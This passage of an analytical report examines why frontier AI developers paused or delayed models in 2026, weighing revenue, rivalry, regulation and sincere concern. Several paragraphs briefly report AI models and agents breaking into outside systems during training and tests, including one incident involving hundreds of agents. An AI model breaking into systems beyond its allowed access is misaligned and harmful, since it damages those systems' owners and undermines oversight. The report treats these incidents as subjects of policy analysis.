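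Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that whoever wins in AI wins overall, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Companies could still carry out the first stage, which didn't require slowing down. But even in that stage, thezvi finds that developers have given evaluators less than the promised employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

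Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's temporary changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". He also thought companies had not yet used the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place.

### What followed in October and November

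Developers kept releasing new models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before it listed its shares. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI said they meant to slow their work, not stop it.

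METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers interviewed staff and studied about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The data cover the weeks before and after Amodei's call to slow down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He acknowledged that Anthropic had removed much of the detail from the public report, partly for commercial reasons and partly to avoid showing others how to go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, 2026, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*).

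A company can pause and still make more progress in a year than it did the year before. If Anthropic worked at twice the previous year's speed but made no progress for six weeks, it would still advance 77 per cent further. The actual loss is smaller, because Anthropic continued smaller-scale research while it delayed pretraining, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

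During the delay, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and was transferring more than 100 others. It also fixed over 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A developer that only wanted favourable headlines would have little reason to move so many researchers away from its next product. But Amodei presented the measures as experiments, so the company can end them when it likes.

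The Anthropic measure most clearly linked to speed was its 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build stronger ones. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, with extensions if a qualified agency thinks they are necessary. The delay Anthropic accepted on its own was therefore at most a quarter of the delay it was prepared to accept if its rivals had to wait too.

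OpenAI responded to Amodei's second essay within hours. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable a superintelligence becomes relative to people, but call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. A few days earlier, OpenAI had published figures on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and proposed that developers use it to track their pace. If they all reported such figures promptly, they could notice when a rival sped up, as firms must to sustain restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis. But perplexity is a poor measure of abilities that a model gains later in training.

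### Testing the explanations

If a long horizon were enough to make companies cautious, those with durable businesses would hold back most, and before anything went wrong. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview fits this pattern, since the company was growing fast and had a lot of future business to protect. Most of the other pauses followed an accident or a failed test. A long horizon could have made those companies cautious too, but only if they had underestimated the danger until then, as Boeing apparently did with the 737 MAX.

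**Revenue dependence** predicts that a developer will protect its current sales and cut back on whatever earns least now. The choice of what to pause fits this well. In the episodes in the table, developers paused training, delayed new models and restricted one set of functions, but none withdrew a model that customers were already paying for. The shelving of GPT-6.1 is harder to explain this way because it risked OpenAI's growth, although releasing an unreliable agent might have cost the company more.

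The worst known break-ins happened during training, so developers had a reason besides revenue to pause training and strengthen controls there while continuing sales. This pattern would be stronger evidence of commercial motives if developers had kept selling a product after customers' use of it had caused comparable damage.

If **rivalry** drives deployment, individual firms should pause only briefly and call for rules that bind everyone. Rivalry explains the clauses about less careful competitors, Anthropic's withdrawn promise and the gap between its 14 days and the 60 to 90 it wants the law to require. Tech Trenches notes that in June Anthropic had offered to slow down only if every rival did the same. Its November delay had no such condition, so rivalry did not rule out restraint. Google and OpenAI released new models while Anthropic was preparing or carrying out its delay, as a company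 in a race would fear, but they may have planned those releases long before.

**Fear of regulators or courts** should produce restraint that is easy for governments to see. By August, the White House was planning to vet frontier models before release, and US lawmakers were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). OpenAI told the administration about its plan to delay Astra. Trump's rejection of a slowdown should have reduced federal pressure, yet two of OpenAI's decisions to hold back and Anthropic's longest training delay came afterwards. Some threat remained, because Democrats were about to take control of Congress in January and the companies also faced a lawsuit seeking to stop AI development.

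Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects to Amodei's proposal on the grounds that a developer might welcome rules that kept newcomers out. The proposal would exempt smaller companies, which weakens the objection, but a newcomer would still face the rules once it reached the frontier.

**Sincere concern** should lead a developer to accept costs even when doing so brings no publicity. Mythos Preview is again the best example, since Amodei described the cost only months later. The staff transfers also support this explanation. But sincere concern does not require a developer to stop if its leaders think their rivals are more dangerous.

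StanislavKrym (2026) posted the news to LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A reader there put rough numbers on the belief that a good outcome is more likely if Anthropic builds the decisive system than if a rival does. The reader supposed that the chance is 80 per cent if Anthropic builds it and 60 per cent if a rival does. If each is equally likely to get there first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70 per cent. If Anthropic stopped for good, it would fall to 60 per cent.

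A short delay could still be worthwhile. If it raised the chance of success with Anthropic's system from 80 to 85 per cent, the overall odds would stay the same even if Anthropic's chance of being first fell from 50 to 40 per cent. So a leader who cared only about humanity and trusted his own company more than the others would pause briefly, keep competing and ask for a law. A leader who cared about profit might do the same. The difference lies in whether the company really is safer, and thezvi objects that Amodei has not explained why he believes it is, or how he would find out if he were wrong.

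Restraint can also have commercial benefits. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, so that those companies will copy it. If caution helps a developer hire scarce researchers and reassure customers, it offsets some of its own cost. Alberto mentions a more cynical reading, that the September essay was marketing for the share listing. The listing may explain why Amodei spoke when he did, but does not easily explain the hold on Mythos Preview, which began nine months before the shares started trading.

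### Companies with other sources of income

Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so delaying an AI model threatens a smaller share of their income than of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. If dependence on AI revenue were the main obstacle to caution, Google and Meta should have held back more. The table compares each company's 2026 announcements with the safety grades independent experts gave it in December 2025. The grades come from an index published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

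| Developer | Main source of income | Safety grade, December 2025 | Restraint announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI | C+ | Limited Mythos Preview, paused some training environments, delayed its next model |
| OpenAI | AI | C+ | Paused training twice, restricted Astra's cyber functions, shelved GPT-6.1 |
| Google | Advertising | C | Restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon |
| Meta | Advertising | D | Delayed a Muse model |

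The two companies that depend on AI for their revenue announced the most restraint and received the higher grades, the opposite of what we would expect if revenue dependence discouraged restraint. But with only four companies, chance alone would put those two in the top places one time in six. The grades predate the events of 2026, so they are useful as a separate measure, but they partly reward companies for publishing their policies. A secretive company could therefore receive a lower grade and also appear to pause less often. The experts rated no company highly, and gave none above a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people.

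The companies also faced different dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic had the most capable models, so they were likely to reach a dangerous threshold first. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, still scored the two level in late November. OpenAI was also responsible for the most serious known break-in, which involved hundreds of agents. A less advanced or less accident-prone company would have less reason to pause, whatever its source of income.

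Meta and Anthropic are slightly easier to compare, because both discovered that models had broken into outside systems during misconfigured tests. Anthropic paused some of its training, and Meta delayed a model. Google also disclosed a break-in, but then released several models in quick succession. It may have fixed the fault without needing a pause, or its advertising business may depend on AI more than it appears to. People who ask a rival's chatbot their questions make fewer Google searches, so Google has existing profits to defend in the race as well as new ones to win.

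Even the dates of a pause can be hard to establish. One LessWrong reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a generation of models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule, so the November delay could have been partly a normal gap between projects. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish an analysis of its speed, but that analysis would also come from the company itself.

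The larger gap in the record is the decisions that developers never announced. A manager may reject a dangerous product before it has a release date, or drop a safety measure before anyone formally proposes it. Anthropic first disclosed its pretraining delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, which described a postponement of "more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. Misleading investors in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so the disclosure is better evidence than the essay that followed. Google and Meta were already listed and had no share offering to prepare for, so if either had quietly delayed its next model by six weeks, the public might never have heard about it.
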